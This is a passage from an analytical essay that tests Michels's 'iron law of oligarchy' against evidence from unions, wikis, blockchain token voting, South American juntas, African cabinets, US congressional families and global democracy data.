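If the printers' union did become an oligarchy, defenders of Michels can say the law just took longer to apply there. No example can disprove a law without a time limit, so Thomas Diefenbach challenged the individual steps of Michels's argument in a 2019 paper, which Lassila, Kimppa and colleagues (2020) summarise. Lassila and colleagues were not sure he had refuted those steps, and thought he had turned the iron law into an "Iron Threat".

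Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an oligarchy. In 2005 the sociologist Darcy Leach proposed defining it as an entrenched minority holding illegitimate power, whether formal or informal. This definition covers a group with no official leaders in which three old friends settle everything beforehand, without making every elected committee an oligarchy. But researchers then have to judge which power is legitimate, which is harder than counting committee seats.

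Setting a time limit makes the law testable, but the result can depend heavily on the limit. Suppose every democratic union has a 2 per cent chance each year of falling under the control of a clique. About 18 per cent would have fallen after ten years, about half after 35 years and 98 per cent after 200 years.

Suppose also that members of a union under a clique have an 8 per cent chance each year of regaining control. In the long run, a share s of unions will be oligarchies, where the number falling equals the number recovering:

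0.02(1 − s) = 0.08s, so s = 0.2

Almost every union in this example eventually becomes an oligarchy, yet four out of five are democratic at any given time. Michels could be right that democratic organisations always become oligarchies and still be wrong about what most organisations are like. To find out, researchers need to count returns to democracy as carefully as oligarchic takeovers.

### Several hundred wikis

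In *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, Shaw and Hill tested the law on wikis, websites that volunteers write and edit together. Wikis remove the practical obstacles Michels described, since nobody has to travel to a meeting. Each wiki has administrators, who can delete pages and block users, but the software doesn't limit their number, and adding one requires no extra resources.

Shaw and Hill began with 76,473 wikis hosted by the company Wikia and took the 1 per cent with the most contributors. After they removed faulty records, 683 were left. The typical wiki in this group had 218 contributors and seven administrators. They followed each wiki week by week until April 2010, and asked whether three things changed as the number of contributors grew:

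| Sign of oligarchy | Change when the number of contributors doubles |
|---|---|
| A wiki appoints a new administrator | Odds fall by about 14% |
| Administrators edit pages about rules and policy | About 2% more edits |
| Administrators undo the work of experienced contributors | About 3% more reversals |

The last two effects are much smaller than Shaw and Hill say. They write that a 1 per cent rise in contributors brings rises of 3 and 5 per cent, but their regression coefficients imply rises of 0.025 and 0.045 per cent. They acknowledge that for a typical wiki the changes amount to fractions of an edit per week.

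The fall in new appointments is larger. The wiki about Seattle, for example, appointed no administrators after late 2005, although people kept joining until the data end in 2010. But Shaw and Hill's count of contributors includes everyone who ever made an edit, even people who left years ago. When more people were active in a given week, a wiki was more likely to appoint an administrator. According to Shaw and Hill's table, wikis that already had many administrators were also more likely to appoint one, although they write the opposite in their text. The closed leadership they describe may partly reflect the many former contributors in their count who never wanted to be administrators.

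They also compare wikis of different sizes as well as the same wiki at different times, so not all of the pattern comes from growth. *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (Konieczny, 2009) followed the development of one important Wikipedia policy and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. It gives more detail on how people reached decisions, but it covers one policy on one unusually successful site.

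Contributors can also leave a wiki far more easily than workers can leave a union. In Powers and Lehmann's simulations, easy exit restrained leaders, but Shaw and Hill cite research on voluntary associations that suggests the opposite. Both effects are plausible. People who leave escape a bad administrator, but they take their votes and complaints with them, so those who stay may find the administrator harder to remove.

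### Votes for sale

Some blockchain projects let people vote with digital tokens, usually one vote per token. Programs can carry out the results automatically, and anyone can inspect the record. Chainalysis, a blockchain data company, reported in 2022 that in ten large projects of this kind, fewer than 1 per cent of token holders had 90 per cent of the voting power. Rainer Feichtinger and colleagues also found highly concentrated voting rights in the 21 projects they studied in 2023.

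These figures are poor evidence for Michels's law, because power may have been concentrated from the start. Founders and early investors often receive large initial blocks of tokens, and votes are weighted by tokens held, so unequal wealth becomes unequal formal power. If only 10 per cent of all tokens take part in a vote, someone with just over 5 per cent of the total can decide it alone.

Token counts can also misstate how concentrated power is. One person can hide concentration by spreading tokens over many accounts. An exchange may hold the tokens of thousands of customers in one account, which exaggerates concentration unless the exchange votes with those tokens.

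That happened on Steem, a social media blockchain, in 2020. The businessman Justin Sun bought the company that held a large block of its tokens, and the network's operators froze those tokens. Several exchanges then used their customers' tokens to help him replace the operators. Within weeks, many users had copied the software and records to a new blockchain called Hive, which issued no tokens for Sun's block. Sun kept control of Steem but could not stop much of its community from leaving.

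### Juntas that lasted

Governments are harder to copy, and they can use force against people who try to leave. If Tullock was right about juntas, one officer should usually have ended up ruling alone. South America offers examples for and against:

| Country | Who took power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1973–1990 | Heads of the army, navy, air force and police | Army chief Augusto Pinochet became president and stayed until the end |
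| Argentina, 1976–1983 | Heads of the army, navy and air force | Four generals in turn held the presidency for more than a few weeks |
| Brazil, 1964–1985 | The armed forces | Five generals served as president, one after another |

Even in Chile, Pinochet did not rule entirely alone. He dismissed the head of the air force in 1978, but the junta kept the power to make laws and normally needed all its members to agree. When he lost a referendum on staying in office in 1988, the other commanders would not help him overturn the result. The Argentine and Brazilian officers changed presidents repeatedly without giving up military rule, so power in both countries stayed with a small group rather than a single general.

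Three cases are too few to show how often juntas end in dictatorship. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz have collected data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They also rate how far each leader rules personally, for example by controlling senior appointments and the security services without needing anyone else's consent.

In 2017 Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright reported that personal rule had grown from 23 per cent of dictatorships in 1988 to about 40 per cent. But that share can grow without any dictator gaining power. If 23 out of 100 dictatorships are personal and 40 of the others become democracies, the personal share rises to 38 per cent because only 60 dictatorships are left. Many communist and military regimes fell around 1990, which probably explains part of the rise.

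The result also depends on whether we count years or regimes. Suppose that one country has a personal dictator for 30 years, while another has six juntas that last five years each. Personal rule accounts for half of the years but only one of the seven regimes. Counting years gives more weight to longer-lasting regimes, which makes concentration look more common than counting each regime once.

### Who gets a place in the cabinet

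Patrick Francois, Ilia Rainer and Francesco Trebbi (2015) examined power-sharing in 15 African countries, most of which were autocracies for much of the period since independence. They identified the ethnic group of each cabinet minister in that period and compared each group's share of posts with its share of the population.

Groups held posts roughly in proportion to their size, even in the most powerful ministries. If a leader had needed only a bare majority and could have left everyone else out, as in Baron and Ferejohn's legislature, many groups would have received nothing. The leader's own group did receive extra posts, but its advantage was similar to that of the party that forms a government in a parliamentary democracy.

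Francois, Rainer and Trebbi explain this by two threats to the leader. Groups outside the government may start a revolution, which gives the leader a reason to include them. The leader also has a reason to keep any minister from becoming too strong, because ministers may attempt a coup. Together, these threats could lead to power sharing even if the leader would prefer to keep all the power.

These findings are compatible with the evidence of personal rule, because the two sets of data measure different things. A president may give a group with a fifth of the population four of 20 ministries and still be able to dismiss all four ministers at any time. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965 to 1997, reshuffled his ministers so often that few could build a following. The group's leaders get salaries and patronage, but they have little power if they cannot resist the president. The benefits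 also may not reach ordinary members of the group.

### Families that stay in politics

Power can also persist by passing to relatives. In 2009 Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Jason Snyder studied political families in the United States Congress since 1789 to find out whether serving longer makes a member's relative more likely to enter Congress later.

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder tested whether a legislator's time in Congress helps relatives win office. They compared legislators who barely won their first attempt at re-election with legislators who barely lost. Luck largely determines who wins such close races, so the two groups should have had similar families on average. This similarity matters because a rich or famous family may help a politician stay in office and also help her son win a seat, even if her years in Congress make no difference to his chances.

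The narrow winners were more likely to have relatives enter Congress later, and a second method gave the same result. Holding office for longer therefore seems to give relatives an advantage, such as a familiar name or useful contacts. Inherited talent or ambition cannot easily explain the difference, since the narrow losers should have had just as much of both.

Yet the share of members from political families has fallen over the history of Congress. Power can help a family keep power without becoming concentrated in fewer families, as long as enough outsiders win seats. The comparison of close races also applies mainly to politicians who were already vulnerable. A senator who never faces a serious opponent might pass on much more power to relatives, or might have a family so well connected that extra years in office add nothing.

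### Counting the losses

Evidence on whether power concentrates should also include rulers who lose it. Coups removed about two-thirds of the authoritarian rulers in Svolik's count. Of the other 98, popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16. The count excludes rulers who died naturally or stepped down under their regime's own rules, so the figures do not measure how risky it is to be a dictator.

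A ruler's fall often leaves power as concentrated as before. Geddes, Wright and Frantz found that about half of all changes of autocratic regime led to another autocracy. Replacing a dictator with a colleague is usually even less disruptive, because the regime survives. A presidency may therefore keep the same power for 40 years even though individual presidents lose theirs.

Most of the other regime changes led to democracy, but democracies can also become autocracies. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden tracks changes in both directions by asking thousands of experts to rate countries' elections, courts, media freedom and other institutions. In its 2025 report, it counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, with 72 per cent of the world's population living in the autocracies. Forty-five countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic.

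How far democracy has declined depends on how one weights countries. The 2025 report puts the world back at its 1996 level if every country counts equally, but at its 1985 level if countries are weighted by population, because several very populous countries have become less democratic. Egorov and Sonin observe that the share of countries under dictatorship had stabilised while dictatorships' share of the world economy kept growing, mainly because of China.

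A study's starting date matters even more. Democracy spread widely between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, so a study of those decades would suggest that power tends to disperse, while one that began in 2010 would suggest that it tends to concentrate. Since 1900 the world has moved towards democracy overall, with several long reversals, and neither trend looks permanent.

V-Dem's ratings also measure concentration only indirectly. They show whether citizens can replace a government and whether courts and newspapers can restrain it, but not how many people make the decisions. A dictatorship run by a committee of seven and one run by a single man can score similarly for democracy, although power is much more concentrated in the second.

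Power can also disperse when states break up, which ratings of individual countries don't measure. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because colonial empires and then the Soviet Union broke up. Dozens of separate governments now make decisions that officials in London, Paris or Moscow once made. Within the new states, how concentrated power is has varied widely. After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Estonia's voters began to change their governments through elections, while Turkmenistan's first president ruled until his death in 2006.
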